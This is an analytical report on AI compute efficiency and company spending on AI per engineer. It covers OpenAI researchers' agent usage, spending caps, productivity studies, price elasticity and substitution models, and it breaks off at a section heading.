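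Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much of the gain in pretraining efficiency comes from better training text and how much from better recipes for building models. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

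Multiplied together, these gains come to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9× a year. This is well below Epoch AI's estimate, but the experiment probably misses some improvements that matter at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that many changes to model design were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure. The experiment also excludes anything AI companies have kept secret. But carefully filtered text may help small models more than large ones, so the 12-fold gain from data might be smaller for large models.

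Individual advances can be much larger than the yearly average. Magic's fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, for example, would take three and a half years at 3× a year. This result alone doesn't establish a faster trend, because DeepSeek's model may not have been the most efficient of its time.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The newest evidence of a change in pace comes from Cotra and Denain of METR, who found that OpenAI's pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) began falling seven times as fast in February 2026. Their calculation excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. If the company's figures are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling about 2% a year before then and has been falling about 14% a year since.

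The loss figures don't directly show how much cheaper training has become. Suppose loss falls by the same amount each time effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises tenfold. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 15× a year before 2026, it would have to grow about 200 million× a year for loss to fall seven times as fast, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 2× a year, it would now have to grow about 140× a year, or 40× in nine months.

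That calculation favours gw's view that OpenAI was catching up. The view also fits Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Two years of progress at 3× a year would give a factor of 9, so a training run four or five times larger would be enough to reach a factor of 40. The real requirement may be higher, because loss usually falls more slowly as models improve. Training on more code could also lower the loss on OpenAI's test sample of code without improving a model as much elsewhere.

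Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Better methods make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, while a larger training run produces a better model without making the old level cheaper to train.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, although it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for the company's models, which also shows loss falling over time.

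Broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, did not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, but presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports. Until there is a better explanation, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the price of a fixed level of performance is also falling seven times faster.

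## What companies now spend on AI per engineer

Many companies' AI bills rose steeply in the first half of 2026, even though tokens were getting cheaper. Gergely's software industry newsletter, *The Pulse*, describes one large company and one young startup where token spending had grown about tenfold in six months. Few companies publish what they spend per engineer. The most detailed figures cover OpenAI's researchers, who are among the heaviest users. Evidence on other companies comes from payment records, interviews and developers who shared their usage data.

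### OpenAI's researchers

In September and November 2026, OpenAI reported on its researchers' use of coding agents. OpenAI's chart shows that daily usage by the median member of its research organisation, valued at API prices, was near zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. In mid-August, the 90th percentile user was above $7,000 a day, about twelve times the median.

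OpenAI also measured how long the agents ran, counting every eight hours as one agent-workday. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the researchers' total working time. An agent that runs day and night completes three agent-workdays every day, so a researcher can reach 3.1 with little more than one such agent.

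Usage had grown again by the second report. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives median usage of $2,400 per researcher per day in October, again at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

The median therefore roughly quadrupled in two months, while running time rose only about 1.8×. Typical researchers may have been catching up with the heaviest users, which would raise the median more than the average. Each hour of agent time may also have cost more, because agents used more expensive models or processed more tokens per hour.

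The highest figure for OpenAI's researchers, Udinmwen's $23,000 a day, is about ten times the October median. The 90th percentile was a similar multiple of the median in August, so the $23,000 may be the 90th percentile rather than the spending of the single heaviest user. At least one small team at OpenAI had come close to that level months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a 30-day bill that Peter Steinberger, who developed the open-source agent OpenClaw, posted after joining OpenAI. A team of three had incurred the bill using about 100 Codex agents, and OpenAI paid it. The bill averaged $14,500 a day per person, or $435 a day per agent.

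#### How fast usage is growing

In October 2026 Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated the recent growth rate with breakpoint fits. A fit of this kind allows the growth rate to change at some date T, which the analyst chooses to match the data as closely as possible. In its simplest form, with t in months, it is:

before T: log2(daily usage) = a + b × t

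after T: log2(daily usage) = a + b × t + c × (t − T)

The doubling time after the break is 1 ÷ (b + c) months. An ordinary trend line would average the slow growth early in the year with the fast growth that followed, and so underestimate the current rate. But this estimate of the current rate depends only on data from after the break, which cover a few months at most.

OpenAI's October figure came out after the estimate, so it can be used to test it. Doubling every month from $600 a day in mid-August gives $2,400 in mid-October, which is the median OpenAI reported. That rate can't last long, because twelve monthly doublings would multiply the median by 4,096, to nearly $10 million a day.

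Growth has been slower among OpenAI staff outside research. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyses Codex usage inside and outside the company. According to OpenAI, the median user's output tokens rose 56× in research, 32× in customer support, 27× in engineering and 13× in legal work between November 2025 and June 2026. Those rates imply doubling times of 1.2 months for researchers, 1.5 for engineers and 1.9 for legal staff. OpenAI's dollar figures cover only the research organisation, so they probably overstate what its other engineers use.

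#### Annual totals and labour costs

Usage of $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year over 250 working days, or $219,000 over 365 days. October's $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 or $876,000. OpenAI doesn't say whether its daily figures include weekends, when agents can keep working even if people are off, so either multiplier could be right.

These totals are the cost of a full year at that rate, which is far more than the median researcher had used. If usage had doubled every month until it reached $600 a day, the previous twelve months would total only about $18,000 to $26,000, with three quarters of that in the last two months.

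Even so, the current rate is high compared with pay. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, puts the pay of a US software engineer at roughly $16,000 a month, or $192,000 a year. Spending at the August median for 250 working days would equal 78% of that annual pay, and at the October median about three times as much. The ratio to OpenAI's own labour costs is probably lower, since leading AI companies pay researchers much more than a typical engineer earns.

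OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about trading staff for agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer is weak evidence of what the agents are worth.

### Other companies

Most US companies spend far less. Dina reports June 2026 data from Ramp, an expense management company, showing that the median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month on AI. The figure is about $611 for the top 10% of firms and $7,500 for the top 1%.

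The last two figures are probably the thresholds for entering each group. They can't both be simple averages, because if the top 1% averaged $7,500, that alone would bring the top 10% average to at least $750. If they are thresholds, the average across all firms is at least $134, about twelve times the median.

Spending per employee among the top 1% grew 14.1% in the latest month. At that rate, it would double about every five months and grow almost fivefold in a year. This is much slower than the monthly doubling among OpenAI's researchers.

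Gergely's interviews with developers at 15 companies show how much AI spending varied in the spring of 2026. A games studio with about 5,000 staff had not introduced Claude Code because it considered $200 a month per developer too expensive. An AI infrastructure startup was spending about $3,000 a month on AI for each of its seven developers, up from about $200 six months earlier. At a financial technology company with about 5,000 staff, some developers spent $500 a day, and an engineer there thought this had effectively doubled the cost of employing them.

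Spending in a single day or week can be much higher. An engineer at a healthcare company spent $1,400 in one day on a long Claude Code session. At an infrastructure company with about 700 staff, the heaviest users normally spent no more than about $1,000 a week, but one person reached about $10,000 after a caching mistake.

These companies are not a representative sample. Gergely looked for interviews after hearing complaints about rising costs, so companies with fast-growing bills were probably more likely to be included.

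The table converts the main figures to dollars per person per month, assuming 250 working days a year for daily figures. Ramp's figures cover all employees, and the others cover people who use coding agents or work in research.

| Date | Population | Statistic | Per person per month | Price basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI research staff | Median | $12,500 | API prices | OpenAI |
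| August 2026 | OpenAI research staff | 90th percentile | $146,000 | API prices | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | OpenAI research staff | Median | $50,000 | API prices | The Rundown AI |
| Spring 2026 | OpenClaw's team of three | Mean | $435,000 | API bill, paid by OpenAI | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | Claude Code users at business customers | Mean | $150–250 | API prices | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | US firms in Ramp's data | Median firm | $11 | Payments | Dina |
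| June 2026 | US firms in Ramp's data | Top 10% | $611 | Payments | Dina |
| June 2026 | US firms in Ramp's data | Top 1% | $7,500 | Payments | Dina |
| Spring 2026 | Seven developers at an AI startup | Mean | $3,000 | Founder's account | Gergely |
| Spring 2026 | Heavy users at a financial technology company | "Some developers" | $10,400 | Engineer's account | Gergely |

Anthropic's mean is probably the best guide to spending per engineer at an ordinary company that has adopted coding agents, because it covers many employers and includes only people who use the product. But it leaves out what the same developers spend on other companies' tools.

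### Why the figures are hard to compare

#### List prices and actual costs

OpenAI's figures don't show what the company pays to run its models, as The Rundown AI points out, though Fortune (2026) described the $600 a day as computing costs. If OpenAI's gross margin is 50%, as Epoch AI guesses, October's median usage of $2,400 cost the company about $1,200.

The higher figure can still be the better measure of what OpenAI gives up when computing capacity is scarce, because every token a researcher uses is then one that OpenAI can't sell to a customer. If capacity is idle, the extra cost of a researcher's usage may be little more than electricity.

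List prices also change. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports that on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, and cut its output and cached input prices by 80% too. Work with Luna that counted as $600 a day before the cut would have counted as $120 after it. OpenAI's dollar figures could therefore understate the growth in tokens, depending on which models its researchers used.

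Other companies pay closer to list price. Gergely found that the coding tool Cursor offered discounts starting at 5% to customers spending more than about $1 million. Companies spending over $5 million a year on Claude had received no discount from Anthropic.

#### Subscriptions

With flat-rate subscriptions, by contrast, the bill can be far below the list price of the usage. *State of AI coding spend* covers 800 developers who submitted their usage records. About half used at least $1,000 a month at API prices, and about 73% used more than $400, but most paid only $100 to $200 for a Claude Max subscription. These developers chose to take part, so the typical subscriber probably uses less.

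A forecaster who relies on payments would record such a developer at $200 a month, and one who relies on API prices would record $1,000. The $200 figure is right for this year's budget, but the $1,000 figure better indicates what the developer might cost if sellers stop offering flat rates for heavy use. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Anthropic has already blocked subscribers from using OpenClaw and similar tools because it considered their demand for computing unsustainable at a flat rate. OpenAI, by contrast, allowed OpenClaw's users to run agents through a $23 monthly subscription.

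Token counts don't solve the problem either, because most tokens are cheap cached text. In the 800 developers' records, 94.8% of tokens were text the model reread from the cache, and 0.2% were output.

#### Payment records

Ramp sees only the payments its customers make through its service, so it may miss large contracts paid by other means, or AI use included in a general cloud bill. The gap could be large, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Ramp's median may therefore be too low for big employers, although missing contracts are unlikely to change the conclusion that most small firms spend little.

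The top of Ramp's range could overstate how much employees use AI. The range covers computing power as well as AI tools, and a startup that sells an AI product may pay for a lot of computing to serve its customers. Dividing that cost by the number of employees gives a large figure even if the employees use few tokens.

#### Employees and engineers

Spending per employee is lower than spending per engineer wherever engineers are the main users:

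spending per engineer = spending per employee × engineers' share of spending ÷ engineers' share of staff

The AI startup in Gergely's interviews has about 15 employees, seven of them developers. If only the developers used AI, its $3,000 per developer would be $1,400 per employee. If engineers made up a tenth of a company's staff and accounted for all its AI spending, $611 per employee would be $6,110 per engineer. Converting Ramp's figures to spending per engineer requires knowing each firm's mix of staff.

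#### Means and medians

A few heavy users can raise the mean far above the median. Suppose 1,000 engineers each use $200 of AI a month and a team like Steinberger's joins them. The mean rises from $200 to about $1,500, but the median stays at $200. A finance department needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of engineers gives the total bill. Multiplying OpenAI's median by its number of researchers, for example, would badly underestimate the company's total usage. The median better describes how an ordinary engineer works.

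### Budgets, caps and leaderboards

If AI spending grows tenfold every six months, a company that budgets for the year at January's level will use up that budget in about five months. Uber reportedly used up its annual AI budget in four months and then set a cap of $1,500 a month.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta and Walmart alongside Uber as companies that were capping employees' AI use by June 2026. The Information reported that AT&T had begun to limit some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Meta was reportedly reducing what its staff spent on tools from Anthropic and other companies.

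Companies' caps on AI spending vary as much as their bills. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month is $72 per working day. Apple reportedly allows some software engineers up to $300 a day, which would come to $6,250 a month if someone used all of it every working day. That is an eighth of what the median OpenAI researcher used in October. OpenAI doesn't cap its staff's usage, according to SmarterX, which produces a podcast about AI.

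A cap also makes spending a poor measure of demand. A financial company with about 2,000 staff planned to limit each user to around $100, but people used up that amount in three to five working days. If the limit was monthly, the company's records would have shown about $100 per user, although at that pace each user would have spent roughly $420 to $700 a month without the cap.

Some companies had previously encouraged their staff to use more AI by ranking them by the number of tokens they used. Some developers ran agents just to improve their position, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon has since scrapped its leaderboard, according to Constantin, and Meta reportedly withdrew one too, but the healthcare company in Gergely's interviews still had a monthly spending leaderboard and wanted its developers to spend more. Because of tokenmaxxing, part of the growth in early 2026 may have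 come from work that nobody needed, which makes it a doubtful basis for projecting demand.

Companies can also reduce bills without limiting how much their engineers use AI. A software company with about 2,000 staff cut its AI costs 30% by changing the default model. At a larger one, the main coding tool starts each session with a cheaper model, so developers who want a more expensive one have to select it every time. An online retailer with about 2,000 developers instead forbids any model weaker than Claude Opus 4.7 for coding, because one small error in live software could create hours of work.

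About half the people Gergely interviewed worked at companies that had decided not to restrict spending for the time being. Most of these companies had briefly considered limits but didn't want to cut costs before they knew how much the best tools improved productivity, which they were only beginning to measure.

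## How much it pays to spend on AI per engineer

A company makes the most profit by buying tokens for its engineers until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of value. Beyond that point, each extra dollar loses money, even if AI use as a whole is still profitable. The rule is hard to apply because companies know what they pay for tokens but rarely know what an engineer's extra output is worth.

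### The break-even and the last dollar

A simple way around this problem is to assume that an engineer's output is worth what the engineer costs. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and AI raises output by 50%, the extra output is worth

$300,000 × 0.5 = $150,000 a year

or $600 for each of 250 working days. The median usage that OpenAI (2026) reported for its researchers in mid-August was about the same. October's median of $2,400 a day would break even only if AI tripled the output of a $300,000 engineer. For a researcher who costs $1 million a year, a 60% gain would be enough.

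The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that something is wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 isn't using $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia profits from the chips that produce the tokens. AI would have to raise that engineer's output by half to cover that cost.

The break-even is the most a company can spend without losing money, which is usually far more than it should spend. Suppose the gain for a $300,000 engineer, who costs $1,200 a day, depends on AI spending like this:

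| AI spending per day | Gain in output | Value of the gain | Return on each added dollar | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 25% | $300 | $12.00 | $275 |
| $100 | 40% | $480 | $2.40 | $380 |
| $300 | 48% | $576 | $0.48 | $276 |
| $600 | 50% | $600 | $0.08 | $0 |

At $300 a day, the company gets back an average of $1.92 per dollar, but only 48 cents for each dollar after the first $100. It would make more profit by spending $100 a day. A study that finds a 48% average gain can't show this unless it also measures what engineers achieve with less AI spending.

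Extra output can also be worth less than the engineer's pay if the company has little use for more software, or much more if an important product is late.

### Measured gains in productivity

According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with GitHub Copilot in an early experiment were 55.8% more productive at a small set task, building a web server. Later field experiments with 4,867 developers found that AI assistance increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

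METR's trial in early 2025, however, found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Sixteen open-source developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine learning experts by 38%. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026), so self-reported gains are weak evidence.

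METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original study finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants in 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. For these reasons, METR considers the results very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown.

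Studies inside companies cover far more people, but researchers usually can't assign AI at random. Most count merged pull requests, which are code changes that an engineer has proposed and the team has accepted. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. They used the output of engineers who had neither tool to estimate what the adopters would have merged without one. Adopters merged 24% more than this estimate over the next four months, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain didn't clearly fade. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025.

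The gain also rose with use. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. Part of this difference may arise because engineers use agents more when their work suits agents. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that placed no limit on tokens. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company nearly reached it in the tenth month. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience, to about 1.5 times its earlier level after adjustment for company-wide changes.

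The added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this encourages it. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The company was unusually keen on AI, so He and colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

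The table converts these results into break-even spending for a $300,000 engineer, assuming that the extra work is as valuable as the rest:

| Result | Gain in output | Break-even per working day |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, new participants | 4% | $50 |
| He and colleagues, on starting to use AI | 12% | $144 |
| METR's second trial, returning participants | 22% | $263 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, average | 24% | $288 |
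| He and colleagues, with accumulated use | 50% | $600 |

Even the smallest gain would be worth almost four times Anthropic's average of $13 per active day for Claude Code users. Ordinary spending therefore probably pays for itself, unless AI slows developers down, as it did in METR's first trial, or the extra code has little value.

### What higher spending adds

In *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, analysed 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. The 20% who spent least used about $3 of tokens each in the quarter and merged 11 pull requests, while the 20% who spent most used $1,822 and merged 23. The median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, and the top 10% used 69 million.

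Jellyfish concludes that extreme use isn't cost effective, but its figures look more favourable when compared with developers' pay. The extra $1,819 spent on tokens came with 12 more pull requests, or $152 for each. A developer paid $300,000 a year who merges 11 pull requests a quarter costs about $6,800 per pull request. Even if AI caused only a tenth of the increase, each extra pull request would cost about $1,500 in tokens.

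These figures also allow a rough estimate of the best level of spending. If output is proportional to spending raised to the power e, the last dollar returns exactly a dollar when

AI spending = e × value of output

A curve through Jellyfish's lowest and highest groups gives an e of about 0.12, so doubling the spending goes with about 8% more pull requests. For output worth $300,000 a year, the formula gives AI spending of about $35,000 a year, or $140 per working day. The top fifth spent about $29 per working day.

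The estimate of $140 is probably too high. Productive developers may use more tokens because they have more work to do. If only half of the relationship between token use and productivity is causal, the best level of spending falls to about $70. The estimate also relies on extending the curve well beyond the spending that Jellyfish observed. DORA, a software research programme at Google, agrees that teams with the highest budgets often get only slightly more done for ten times the cost.

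#### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to directly compare spending on agents with spending on people. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the cost of the human labor behind this progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who had spent about 140 hours on six changes that together gave a 9.8% improvement. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind other changes. From both sources, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150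 an hour.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and chip time, with 32 H100s for experiments. The gains reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's, and considered the rest too brittle or useless.

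The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon is a break-even point, like the $600 a day, so a company should usually stop spending on the agent before reaching it. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more, while a human would need $2,500 to achieve the same improvement. The agent's horizon is then $2,500. METR's rule is to spend on the agent until another dollar would achieve just as much if spent on a human. Here that means stopping at $500, which saves $2,000.

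The test is weak evidence about typical engineering budgets. Experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, so tokens were the smaller part. The agents worked without engineers, and an engineer and an agent together might achieve more than either would alone. The starting code already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the dollar figures are probably out of date.

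### How spending responds to lower prices

As AI gets cheaper, a company can afford uses that weren't worth paying for before. Whether its bill rises depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is e and the price falls by a factor of k, then

new spending ÷ old spending = k^(e − 1)

For a tenfold fall in price:

| Price elasticity | Tokens bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5× | 0.5× |
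| 1.0 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.3 | 20× | 2× |

Small errors in the elasticity therefore lead to large errors in projected spending. The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. For AI, this would mean that reducing the computing needed per token increased total computing, which requires an elasticity above one.

Most estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy many companies' models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that sell the same open model at different prices, which holds the model's quality constant. It finds elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

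But a buyer can easily switch to another seller of the same model, so these figures should be higher than the elasticity of demand for AI as a whole. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some customers, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that the Jevons paradox applies in the short run. They say demand may respond more over several years, because companies need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

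In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7 for the typical model by comparing models and adjusting for capability, speed and other features. If expensive models have advantages that these measures miss, buyers will look less sensitive to price than they are. To avoid this problem, the researchers looked for price changes unrelated to quality, such as other sellers' reactions to the arrival of DeepSeek's cheap models in January 2025, but those sellers hardly changed their prices. The estimate also conflicts with how businesses set prices, since a seller facing an elasticity below one could raise its price and earn more.

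The demand elasticity estimated in Lisk (2026) depends heavily on the assumed size of the market, including potential customers who bought nothing. Reducing that size from 2 to 1.5 times the base figure raised the elasticity from 0.78 to 1.10. With an elasticity of 0.78, a tenfold price cut would reduce spending by about 40%, while with 1.10 it would raise spending by about 26%.

Other analyses of OpenRouter data also give values near one. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi estimates almost exactly one, but finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in token use within a given model. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, finds that demand responds weakly to price overall, with some signs of a Jevons effect for very cheap models.

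A sale in the summer of 2026 was closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that buyers paid up to 60% less for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and up to 90% less for the smaller Luna. Daily token use rose 5.6× for Terra and 13.8× for Luna, but only 1.1× for Sol, a third model whose price didn't change. At the full discounts, the implied elasticities are about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, so spending rose about 2.2× and 1.4×.

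These numbers overstate how much total AI use responds to price. About three quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. After the sale, their prices doubled from their lowest level, yet average use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the sale.

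Price also explains little of the longer trend. Zhang and colleagues find that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35× a year, while the price of AI of a given quality fell about 71% a year. Falling prices could explain all of that growth only if the elasticity were almost 3. New customers, better models and new kinds of work must account for much of it, so a projection based only on price and elasticity would miss most of what has increased AI bills.

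### Replacing engineers' time with AI

Spending per engineer also depends on how easily AI can replace engineers' time. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

output = [L^((s − 1)/s) + (a × T)^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

Here L is hours of engineers' time, T is the number of tokens, and a is the productivity of a token relative to an hour of work. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily a company can switch between engineers' time and tokens. Tokens can replace engineers in most tasks when s is high, but each is of little use without the other when s is low.

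A company gets the cheapest mix when the last dollar spent on tokens adds as much output as the last dollar spent on wages. If w is the hourly wage and p is the price of a token, this happens when

T ÷ L = a^(s − 1) × (w / p)^s

Multiplying both sides by p/w gives the ratio of AI spending to wages:

AI spending ÷ wages = (a × w / p)^(s − 1)

The term in brackets is the cost of an engineer's work relative to the same amount of AI work. It rises tenfold if tokens become ten times cheaper or ten times more productive. For a company that now spends 10% as much on AI as on wages, the result would be:

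| Elasticity of substitution | Change in the ratio | New AI spending as a share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32× | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1× | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3.2× | 32% |
| 2 | 10× | 100% |

Cheaper AI raises the ratio only if s is above 1. If s is 0.5, a tenfold price cut leads each engineer to use 3.2 times as many tokens, but the bill falls by two thirds. If s is 2, the same cut leads each engineer to use a hundred times as many tokens, and the bill rises tenfold.

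In this model, s is also the price elasticity of tokens per engineer when wages stay the same. The OpenRouter studies mostly measure how buyers choose between models and sellers, not whether they use an engineer or an agent, so they are not good evidence that s is about 1.

#### Review, testing and decisions

Bottlenecks keep s low. Someone has to decide what to build, check the code and test whether it works. If only engineers can do these things, more AI-written code just adds to the work waiting for them. When s is below 1, engineers' time limits output, however many tokens are used.

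A formula called Amdahl's law shows how tight the limit can be. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

Dubach estimates that writing code makes up 25–35% of software work. If the share is 30%, doubling the speed of coding raises total output by only 18%. Even instant coding would raise it by only 43%, so the 50% gain in the break-even example would require AI to speed up other parts of the job too.

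The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this limit. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging, so handing much of the checking to AI doesn't seem to have caused obvious damage by April 2026. But AI helped little in older code, where output barely rose.

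*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites less encouraging data from a broader panel of 22,000 developers tracked by the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. A company in that position should subtract the cost of extra reviews and repairs from the value of the added code before deciding how many tokens to buy.

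The elasticity of substitution (s) can change as AI improves. Agents that reliably test and review code would remove a bottleneck and raise s, which could make AI spending rise instead of fall even if token prices followed the same path.

### The argument over rationing

Companies have to set budgets before they know any of these numbers well. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen 2026, with Joe Mohen) argues against strict caps because a company can correct overspending in the next quarter but may never recover from falling behind. It proposes judging AI by the cost of finished work. In one example, three employees who had never built a website made one in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000. Counting the employees' time at $1,200 a day each would add $10,800, still leaving a large saving. But Cohen and Mohen chose the example to make their case,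 and a company would also need to count failed projects.

Some employers fear that differences in access to AI will grow. TechStackups' *How Much Should You Be Spending on Tokens Per Employee?*, an AI-assisted roundup, quotes Iain Dunning, head of AI at the trading firm Hudson River Trading, who doubts that "token poor" staff can keep up with "token rich" ones. Dunning mentions a team that reported being 50% more productive and says the firm pays $100 a day for that. If the gain were real, $100 would buy $600 of extra output from an engineer who costs $300,000 a year, but METR's first trial showed that such reports can be very wrong.

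The opposing view is that AI usage without measured output is waste. Cognition sells a coding agent and so benefits from heavy use, but its chief executive, Scott Wu, told a podcast that some companies had got "carried away" by ranking engineers by token use (Fortune, 2026). DORA points to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. One engineer told Gergely about asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, to avoid being seen as using too little AI.

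OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) argues that a cheaper model can cost more overall if it needs more attempts or more human review. OpenAI has an obvious interest in selling expensive models, but the reasoning is sound. For example, a task might cost $2 with one model and $10 with another, but the cheaper model's work might take an engineer ten minutes longer to check. At $150 an hour, the extra checking costs $25, which is more than the $8 saved on the model.

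The field studies give Cohen and Mohen some support. At the company with no token limits, gains grew with each developer's own experience, so restricting access may delay those gains. At Microsoft, engineers were much more likely to try Copilot CLI if colleagues were already using it, so a strict cap could slow adoption, although the pattern may arise because similar engineers work together. Neither result shows that starting late does permanent harm, and developers who start later may make the same gains within months.

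This evidence favours giving most engineers enough tokens to learn with, but it doesn't justify unlimited budgets for the heaviest users. Returns on the last dollar are probably lowest among those users, though some of them may be doing the most valuable work, and a flat cap doesn't distinguish between the two. A company could learn more by raising the cap for a random selection of engineers and comparing their completed work with that of the others, including the cost of reviews and later repairs. Trials so far have mostly varied whether developers could use AI, not how much they could spend on it.

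## How future spending per engineer is projected

Nobody has yet measured the return on extra AI spending well, so forecasters project budgets by extending recent growth, taking a share of salary, assuming that ordinary companies will catch up with the leaders, relying on an analyst's judgement, or adding up what an engineer's agents would cost. Most results fall between $100,000 and $600,000 per engineer per year, but simply extrapolating recent growth gives hundreds of millions of dollars.

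### Extending recent growth

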